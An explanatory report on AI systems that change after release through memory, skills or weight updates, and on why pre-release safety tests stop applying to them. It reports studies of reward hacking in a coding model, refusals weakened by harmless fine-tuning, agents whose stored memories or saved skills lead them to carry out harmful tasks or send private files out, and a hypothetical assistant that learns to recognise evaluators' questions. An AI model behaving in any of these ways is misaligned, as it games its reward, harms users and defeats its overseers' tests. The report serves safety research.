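# AI systems that learn and update after release: unknown risk, untraceable failures and irreversible harm

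## How AI systems change after release

A frozen AI system carries nothing over from one use to the next. Every user who asks it the same question, whether on Monday or Friday, gets an answer from the same range of possibilities. Many AI systems now in use do change. Some keep notes about the people who use them. Developers replace others with newer versions every few months, and a few systems adjust their inner workings according to how users react. These are all updates, meaning any change to a released system, whether to the model, its stored memory, its instructions or the software around it.

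The difference matters for safety because developers and government institutes do much of their testing before release, and the results apply only to the version they tested.

### Training, weights and checkpoints

Most of these systems contain a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it one small piece at a time. The model has billions of numbers called weights. It turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next piece.

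At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training feeds the model enormous amounts of text and, after each batch of guesses, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct continuation more likely. A weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L measures how wrong the guesses were, ∂L/∂w is how fast that error grows as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 after "The capital of France is", one step might raise that to 0.61. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it writes, so the step also unintentionally changes the probabilities of words in other sentences.

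Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. A typical product combines one checkpoint with software, such as a chat window, some standing instructions and perhaps a search tool.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, on a smaller and more specific body of material. In some cases the model learns to imitate example answers. In others, known as reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely and the low-scoring kind less likely. The score can come from paid raters, from a program that checks whether code runs, or from a user who presses "accept". Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI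 Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez points out that later training can overwrite this safety training, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

### Frozen systems and three levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by where experience leaves a trace and how long that trace lasts. The lowest level is the frozen system, such as a translation tool that handles each sentence afresh.

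AI systems can also learn within a session. If a cook tells a chatbot that she has no oven, every recipe it offers in that conversation takes this into account, because the model reads the earlier messages before each reply. When she opens a new conversation the next day, the model no longer has those messages, and it suggests a roast.

With stored memory, the system writes information to an external store and reads it back in later sessions. With the memory feature switched on, the same cook gets stove-top recipes a month later. Her chatbot's weights have not changed. The software has found a note that she has no oven and added it to the text the model reads. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include at this level coding agents that keep files of notes and systems that look up documents before answering.

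At the last level, the weights themselves change. If the recipe service retrained its model every night using data on which suggestions people cooked, the cook would start to see different recipes, and no note would explain why.

Pacchiardi and colleagues express all this in one formula. The system draws its output from a distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system, z stays at its release value. Learning within a session adds the conversation so far to z, stored memory adds the contents of the store, and weight learning makes the weights a changing part of z. One system can learn in all three ways at once.

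Continual learning, in the strict sense, is lasting change in a system's behaviour after release, caused by its own experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues also use the term for learning within a session, which barely fits this definition because it is lost when the session ends. Stored memory and changed weights both fit, but stored memory is much easier to repair. According to Barez's essay, an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

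Deleting an item from an AI system's memory may not undo its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes how an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) reuses what it stores. The agent may condense a remark into a summary, turn the summary into a working rule, and build the rule into a reusable skill. Deleting the original remark leaves the summary, rule and skill in place, and the survey found little evidence on how to repair them.

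### New versions, pooled learning and personal learning

People often say that an AI product "learns from its users" when they mean quite different things.

When people notice that an AI system has changed, the cause is usually a new version. The developer collects data, perhaps including users' conversations, trains a new checkpoint, tests it and releases it. People decide on each of these steps, and the weights don't change between releases. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore don't count new versions as continual learning, nor do they count one-off fine-tuning by a customer. A new version can still be a large change. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes small steps that continue from the previous checkpoint, such as version 1 to 1.1, from retraining in which a successor inherits only data and methods. It also describes how an update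 affects systems built on the model. Companies fine-tune a general model for medicine, law or finance, other teams adapt the result for a particular task, and applications are built on top. A change to the general model can break abilities in the systems built on it and force everyone who maintains them to tune again.

Pooled learning updates one model using all users' reactions and gives the updated model to everyone. The ride-hailing company Lyft has worked this way since 2021, according to *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026). Lyft's algorithm matches drivers with passengers hundreds of millions of times a year and uses the outcome of each match to revise its estimates for later ones. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments before the global launch.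 Pooled learning can differ little from releasing new versions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses users' reactions to train a new checkpoint of its coding model as often as every five hours and tests each one before release, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

Personal learning stays with one user, so the cook's note about her oven affects nobody else. After some months, two people who started with identical systems will have systems that behave differently, whether the learning is stored in notes or in weights.

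The risks depend on whether a product updates one model shared by all users or a separate model for each user. If a shared model learns a bad behavior, the behavior reaches every user. Separate models confine it to one user, but the developer then has as many systems to check as there are users and can't test them all.

### What developers' updates contain

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* covers 143 changelogs, the notices in which developers announce what is new, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. The Future Society, a civil society group, published the analysis on the AI policy blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though the views are the group's and not the OECD's. The group judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm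 that spreads widely through society and through the many products built on a model. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

The updates behind the larger figure can sound mundane. Anthropic let Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer outputs, Mistral added web search to its chatbot, and DeepMind launched a Gemini app for iPhones. Updated models also became more capable than their first releases, improving by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

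The 61.1% measures how often updates extended what a system can do or whom it reaches, not how often they caused harm. An iPhone app counts because it puts the model in front of more people, even if the model's weights stay the same. Changelogs also record only what a developer chose to announce, and the period ended almost two years ago, so the mix may have shifted since. The best-supported finding is that most announced updates were more than bug fixes and few were mainly about safety.

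### What is in use in late 2026

Learning within a session, stored memory and new versions are all very common, but updating a model's weights from live use is rare. Barez wrote in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models, and newer evidence mostly agrees. In a survey dated 2 October 2026, Chen and colleagues still describe the weights of released language models as "largely static", meaning that they do not change automatically with new interactions. A month later, in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), the AI company Engram called text memory (notes, wikis and files of skills) the main way that today's agents accumulate knowledge. The exceptions that do update their weights from live use are pooled systems with a clear and readily available reward signal, such as a completed ride or an accepted line of code. Behdin and colleagues, who would like to see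 many more such systems, concede that most systems trained by reinforcement learning stop learning on release and wait for retraining when performance drops.

One obstacle to updating models after release is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old skills as it acquires new ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason why current language models are largely static. Another obstacle is cost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls retraining all of a model's weights unrealistic for frequent updates. Its experiments also show that methods for updating models are still unsettled. They compared eight ways of updating one small model over three unrelated tasks in a row (using tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions). A method that only rewrote the model's instructions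 improved its finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting points. It changed the weights, but used the model's previous version as a teacher to keep its behaviour close to what it had been.

Assistants that learn about their user by updating their own weights are further from the market. *Sleep-Time Training* (November 2026) describes an assistant that turns each day's exchanges into corrected examples and trains on them while its user is away. It outperformed memory-based alternatives at three model sizes. It also kept 96.3% of its performance when the researchers removed every hint about the user's preferences from the prompts, which suggests that the weights had come to encode those preferences. However, the trial covered four days and used an invented persona and simulated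 services.

Some researchers doubt that weights should change so often. *RADE* (November 2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences in memory outside the model, updating weights only for stable patterns, and testing the model before and after each update to catch lost abilities. If developers follow this advice, AI systems will continue to change mainly through stored memory and new versions for some time.

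### The argument about systems that change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay argues that once an AI system learns in use, test results go out of date and blame becomes harder to assign. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines how learned changes pass to successor models and how anyone could trace unsafe changes to their source and repair them. The Future Society's analysts are more concerned with scale, and compare model updates with the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers. Together these concerns form an argument with four premises.

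1. Developers cannot estimate the risk. A system's inherent risk is the chance and size of harm it carries before any safeguard is counted. In a system that keeps changing, this depends partly on experiences the system has not had yet. The result is an information gap between what a developer would need to know to judge the risk and what it does know.
2. Failures are hard to trace. Traceability is the ability to establish which version, change or experience caused a given harm. After months of learning in use, the cause could lie in the original training, in something the system picked up later, or in the two together.
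3. Updates make copies fail together. Correlated updates are changes that reach many copies together, so that their failures are no longer independent. One fault can then appear in all of them within hours.
4. Some of the harm cannot be undone. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version, and that repairs the system. Irreversible harm, such as a death or a leaked secret, remains after the system's correction or withdrawal.

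The usual conclusion is that learning from mistakes and compensating people for damage, two familiar ways of managing risky technology, are not enough for these systems. Learning from mistakes works if failures happen a few at a time, engineers can find the cause, and the first bad failure leaves something to repair. Compensation works only if victims can connect their loss to somebody's conduct and money can make up for it. Whoever pays must also be able to meet claims that may all arrive in the same week, and an insurer needs some estimate of the risk before setting a price. If any of the argument's premises is true, at least one of these conditions fails. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still support monitoring and liability law, but will also want precautions that take effect before an update reaches its users.

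## How learning from use changes a system's behaviour

When a system learns from use, the developer chooses a score or a rule for saving experience but does not specify the new behaviour in advance. That behaviour depends on what happens during use. It is often an improvement, but sometimes it is a habit that neither the developer nor the users would have chosen.

### Rewards from users' reactions

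Cursor's engineers have described how learning from use changed the behaviour of Composer, the coding model in their editor. When a programmer asks for a change, Composer edits files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software. The editor records how the programmer responds and converts this into reward signals. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes.

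Each five-hour training cycle starts with billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint. At the end, the company runs tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new checkpoint if its scores have not dropped significantly. The cycle is short so that the feedback is about the model being trained rather than an older version. With older feedback, training is more likely to keep reinforcing a habit after it has stopped helping.

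Jackson and colleagues measured the gains by giving some users the old version of Composer 1.5 and others the new one. With the new version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

Composer also learned two tricks. The first came from how the engineers cleaned their data. They discarded every example in which Composer had written an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a bad score. Suppose that on a very hard task Composer writes a valid call 95% of the time and an invalid one 5% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. Training does not penalise the invalid calls, and since the probabilities must add up to one, their share grows. Composer ended up writing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers do not report how they noticed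 this, but they fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second trick was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of success then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so asking scores better. Some of those questions are useful, because some requests are ambiguous. But the reward function did not penalise asking too many questions, and Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. The engineers spotted the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

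Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated training environment gets a higher score, whereas real programmers complain, and each complaint works as a bug report. But programmers complain only about faults they notice. They will soon notice a model that keeps asking questions, but they may keep an edit with a security hole in it for months, and a reward based on kept edits would count that edit as a success.

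### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which a user asked for ordinary Python code and the answer contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly, some of its answers suggested violence, praised Nazis or called for the eradication of humanity.

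How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate because those questions were not chosen for their answers. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The same flawed code therefore had different effects depending on whether the answer appeared to betray the user or honestly meet a request.

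Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Because it appeared late in training, they could avoid it by stopping early and still keep an average of 93% of the coding skill they were training for. They conclude that developers can prevent emergent misalignment with good training practice. That is reassuring for a single training run that a developer can stop, but a model that trains on its users' reactions every day has no final step, so its developer would have to check for misalignment again after every update.

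The most recent large comparison is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

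Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before and 80% after, Δ is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which means it has gone half of the remaining way to the worst possible result.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect wrong answers rather than bad ones. Qwen may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method was applied to only some of its weights. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

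Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Two differences between the studies help reconcile these results. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect consistently. Domingues and colleagues also used many kinds of training data. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, though it increased discrimination on the longer test. Training on wrong financial advice produced misaligned answers 18% of the time. Small models can evidently be susceptible too, but to different kinds of data.

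Studies also disagree about how lasting emergent misalignment is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found the same rapid recovery, then traced most of it to a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work implied.

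Good examples in the training data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when it was told to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations also passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt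 contained hints of code.

All these experiments used deliberately bad data, which a responsible developer would keep out of a training run. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on agents that learn, points out that developers can control training data in this way before release but lose much of that control when a model learns from use. Any bad examples from users would be mixed with a larger number of good ones, and in models trained on such mixtures, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that standard tests missed.

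### Weakened refusals

A model can also become less safe without being trained on any harmful examples. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The training was short and used harmless general instructions, programming exercises, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Even so, 84 of the versions complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model.

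Llama-3.1-8B originally helped with 0.7% of harmful requests. Versions trained further on general instructions or programming exercises helped with between 34% and 84%. The original model refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on 1,600 general instructions began to list the steps, while one trained on 1,600 maths problems still refused.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without overwriting its ability to recognise harmful requests, although people usually describe weaker refusals as forgetting. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the numbers inside the original model, then applied the same classifier to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all of them. But at the last position before the answer begins, the typical gap between harmful and harmless requests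 was only 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions.

So the model still contains the information that a request is harmful, but this information has less influence on how the answer starts. A likely reason is that every training example also teaches the model how to begin an answer, and answers to harmless instructions almost always begin by helping. The classifier can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, the result suggests that a repair should strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing.

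It is hard to predict which training will do this damage. In these experiments, maths problems weakened refusals in only one of the eight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used the same collection of maths problems and found a substantial loss of safety in both models it tested. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The paper also presents a training method that preserves refusals much better. Chance also affects the result. Cao and colleagues ran each training three times, changing only the random starting conditions, and compliance with harmful requests differed by up to 26 percentage points between repeats. A developer can't infer that an update is safe because the training data is harmless. Tests of ability can't show that it is safe either, because a model can lose its refusals and keep its skills.

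Models that produce their own training material have the same problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the model gave fewer and fewer safe answers to harmful requests, even when the coding problems contained nothing harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training.

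### Stored memories and self-written skills

An agent's behaviour can change just as much when its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that writes down strategies that helped and reads them before later tasks. Before it had any memories, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary software repair, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, which recovered less than a third of the loss.

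The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable for the first 50 or so. It then granted a customer's unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. The agent's memory now linked refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Unlike Composer's bad habits, which came from a reward function its developers had designed, this collapse started with one customer's rating.

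Shao and colleagues' agent stopped refusing harmful tasks even though it had been working on repairs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents build up memories from harmless web tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the change, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

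| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories, not the length of the prompt, made the agent less safe. The memories describe how to get things done, such as opening a page, filling in a form and pressing submit. None describes a task that the agent should have turned down, so they make the agent more likely to act. The more memories the agent read before each task, the more often it did something unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, the agents did less harm but also began to refuse harmless requests.

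Some agents turn their experience into skills, which are saved procedures for later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project. The agent finds the skill, follows it and sends the files out again, although the second request was innocent.

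The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. Each combination went through a series of malicious and harmless tasks, then a new session of harmless tasks with only its saved skills carried over. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Most of the damage came early. In the two combinations the researchers examined more closely, three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%. Replacing all the malicious tasks with harmless ones reduced average harm across the combinations from 13.1% to 1.5%.

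That last result is compatible with the finding that harmless memories are enough to make an agent less safe, because the two experiments measured different dangers. Zhao and colleagues ended their experiment with harmful requests, and found that harmless experience made agents more willing to carry them out. Mao, Zhao and colleagues ended theirs with innocent requests, and found that an agent seldom harms an innocent user unless it has saved something harmful first.

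### Safer learning and readable memories

Learning from experience can also make a system safer. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on a record of its own safety failures. Their method first improves the agent's written safety instructions and skills, one piece at a time. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, keeps a change only if the results improve without a loss of safety or usefulness, and stores a record so that changes can be undone. It then trains the agent's weights to make better use of these instructions and skills. On a test of harmful requests, the agent's refusal rate rose from 28.98% to 83.83%. On a separate test, its success rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 59.79% to 61.86%.

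This is good evidence that learning from experience does not inevitably make an agent less safe. What an agent learns depends on what its training rewards, and here the reward included an explicit score for avoiding harm. Such a score is easy to compute in a test environment, where the researchers have planted the attacks and know the right response. Users' clicks and ratings don't provide one, and the customer who received the undeserved refund gave the agent a high rating.

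A second reply is that operators can read written memories as well as delete them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends text-based learning largely because a monitor can inspect what an agent has retained. The post also notes that text is easy to copy, so bad lessons can spread more easily between agents.

This reply works best for stored memory and skills. An operator who reads the customer-service agent's notes could find the lesson about refunds and delete it. A program can do some of this reading, as when Mao, Zhao and colleagues had a second model check each new skill and remove the unsafe parts. They also retired skills that later led to harm. In the new session, harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, but the agents' completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept completion at 52.0%, with harm in 5.3% of tasks.

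Developers cannot read a change to a model's weights as they would read text in a file. Composer's engineers, for example, had to infer from a falling editing rate that the model was avoiding risky edits. Developers can likewise detect weakened refusals and emergent misalignment only by testing the model or examining its internal numbers. They can undo these changes by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but they then lose everything useful the model has learned since.

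Even when reviewers can read a system's memories, they can miss the harm. When an AI judge rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills looked, its average ratings ranged from 3 to 4.2 out of 5 across the different combinations, so a hurried reviewer might well approve them. Some collections of memories are also harmful even though no single memory in them is. In Zhao and colleagues' browser experiment, GPT-4o's memories were all instructions for ordinary web tasks, so a reviewer would have found nothing to delete.

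## Inherent risk and why tests before release miss part of it

Before releasing a system that will keep changing, a developer needs to estimate the harm it could do. Developers usually test the system and count the failures. This works reasonably well for a frozen system, within limits that are easy to calculate, but when a system learns from use, the count applies only to the version tested.

### Inherent risk, residual risk and uncertainty

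Engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a US military safety standard and applies it to AI. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are applied, and residual risk is what remains afterward.

Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a customer's database in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and each deletion costs $50,000. The agent's inherent risk averages $5 per task. If backups recover the data 95% of the time, the residual risk is 25 cents per task.

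Learning from use can change both figures. Suppose the agent picks up careless habits and deletes databases twice as often, which raises the inherent risk to $10. It also learns to skip some backups because they slow it down, and the recovery rate falls to 80%. The residual risk is now $2 per task, eight times what it was. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a similar problem with monitoring software, which developers adjust to the version they release. After the system has learned, the monitor may miss new kinds of failure and raise alarms about inputs that the system now handles correctly.

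An average can also hide how likely and how large a harm is. A system that does $50 million of damage in one of every 10 million tasks has the same inherent risk of $5 per task, but few people would consider the two systems equally acceptable. It is therefore better to report the chance and the size of a harm separately.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel, but nobody has comparable odds for what an assistant will be like after six months of learning from its users. A developer can still assign a subjective probability to a given outcome, and may need one to make a decision, but has no record of similar cases to check it against. Kapusta and colleagues allow for this by asking decision-makers to weigh the known residual risks together with the risk that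 comes from understanding the system poorly.

A learning system involves both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. Its failure rate on the day of release is a risk that tests can estimate. The uncertainty is mostly about what happens afterwards.

### Risk when the system's state can change

For a frozen system, inherent risk is an average over inputs:

R₀ = Σₓ P(x) · H(x, z₀)

Here P(x) is how often users send the input x, z₀ is the system's internal state at release, and H(x, z₀) is the average harm that follows when a system in that state responds to x. A developer can estimate R₀ by looking at the system's responses to a sample of realistic inputs.

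When experience alters the state, different copies can end up in different states, and the average has to include all of them:

Rₜ = Σ_z Pₜ(z) · Σₓ Pₜ(x | z) · H(x, z)

Pₜ(z) is the share of copies in state z at time t. The inputs now also depend on the state, because people react to how a system behaves. For example, an assistant that has become good at security work will attract more security questions.

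In a hypothetical example, every copy of a system fails in 0.02% of tasks at release. Six months later, 90% of the copies still fail at that rate, but 10% have learned a habit that makes them fail in 1% of tasks. The average failure rate is now 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.118%, almost six times the original. A million tests of the released version would have measured the 0.02% rate precisely but given no information about the habit, because it developed after release.

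Learning can also lower the risk. The small agent in the SafeEvolve experiment learned from its own safety failures and became much safer. But a developer can't know from tests of the released version alone whether Rₜ will be higher or lower than R₀.

### A thousand clean tests

Even for a frozen system, a perfect test result leaves some risk. If a system fails in a share p of tasks, the chance that it passes all 1,000 tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.3%. Passing all 1,000 therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

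The true failure rate may be far lower than 0.3%, or zero. But if it is 0.3% and people use the system a million times a day, the system will fail about 3,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random samples of real use, that the graders notice every failure, and that the system stays the same. These assumptions often fail:

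- If the 1,000 tests are really 50 questions in 20 wordings each, and the wording hardly affects the answer, they are worth little more than 50 tests. The limit rises to about 6%.
- If the graders miss half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%.
- If users ask about things that the tests left out, the limit doesn't cover those questions at all.
- If the system learns, the limit holds for the released version and for no later one.

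Repeating the tests after every change could address the last problem, but Chan argues in the slide presentation *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluation methods are too expensive for this. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year, and running 1,000 tests on each would mean 263 billion tests.

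### Many small updates

Even when a developer tests every version, small risks add up. Cursor releases new checkpoints of its coding model as often as every five hours, or up to 1,752 a year. Suppose each checkpoint of some system has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss (an invented figure, not an estimate for Cursor). At that rate of release, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵² ≈ 83%.

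The table gives the chance of at least one unnoticed serious fault in a year for other fault rates and schedules.

| Chance of a fault per checkpoint | One checkpoint a month | One a day | One every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 31% | 83% |
| 1% | 11% | 97% | over 99.99% |

These figures assume that every checkpoint carries the same risk and that faults are independent of each other. But one flaw in the training data might spoil several checkpoints in a row. If faults at the 0.1% rate always came in runs of ten, the chance of at least one fault in a year would be only 16%, but the expected number of faults would still be about 1.75.

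The table also doesn't show that monthly releases are safer. A monthly update contains far more change than a five-hourly one, so it probably has a higher chance of introducing a fault. If it carried the combined risk of a month's small updates, that chance would be about 14% and the yearly figure would again be 83%. Frequent releases also have an advantage, because the next checkpoint may remove a fault within hours. The 83% is the chance of a fault, not of serious harm.

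The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1%. To show that the true rate is no higher than that, a developer could apply the rule of three to checkpoints instead of test questions. It would need about 3,000 checkpoints in a row without a serious fault, which takes 625 days at one every five hours. It would also have to later discover every fault its tests had missed, and keep the training process the same throughout. Few developers could meet these conditions, so for most the fault rate is uncertain in Knight's sense.

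### CodeBot and the expiry of test results

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to illustrate how test results go out of date. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then starts adjusting its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez imagines several ways the evaluators' report could stop being true within six months.

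If security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, it might learn how to exploit them. Nobody would have intended this, but the report's finding that CodeBot had limited ability would then be out of date.

Its refusals might also weaken. Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking, such as a contract to test a client's security. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it will learn that people who object are usually legitimate, and it will give in more often. Someone with bad intentions can then get help by objecting.

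Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and to answer them more carefully than questions from other users. New tests would then give reassuring results that did not apply to ordinary use.

The best-supported part of the CodeBot thought experiment is the weakening of refusals, which the experiments in the previous section found after harmless fine-tuning and in agents that stored memories of harmless tasks. Barez says only that a model could "perhaps" learn from use to recognise tests, and he gives no example. He also writes that CodeBot's evaluation has a "half-life", which suggests a steady and measurable decay, but nobody has measured such a rate. The decay may also be uneven, since a thousand updates might leave the refusals unchanged before the next one weakens them badly.

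Barez and Chan both worry that a system under constant testing will learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. A developer can stop the system from learning directly from the tests by copying it, switching off learning in the copy, testing the copy and then deleting it. But if the developer discards every version that fails a fixed set of questions, the versions that survive hundreds of rounds will still tend to be good at those questions in particular. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly reduces this problem.

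Chan suggests that some kinds of testing may cope better with change, such as testing whether a system treats equivalent situations alike. This can be tested even when the right answer changes over time. Traffic laws may be different in 2030, for example, but a self-driving car should still obey them the same way by day and by night. As Chan points out, nobody has yet applied this method to continual learning, and it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

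### Two possible obstacles to forecasting

If developers can't test every version of a system, they could try to predict how it will develop. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to do this, but describe two obstacles that might prevent it.

One is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes because the gap between them grows exponentially, roughly as d₀ · e^(λt), where d₀ is the initial gap and λ is its growth rate. This is why weather forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks, even though meteorologists understand the equations well. Suppose the gap between two copies of an assistant doubles every week. A difference of one part in a thousand, too small for anyone to notice, becomes as large as the behaviour itself in about ten weeks. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the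 forecast by only ten weeks.

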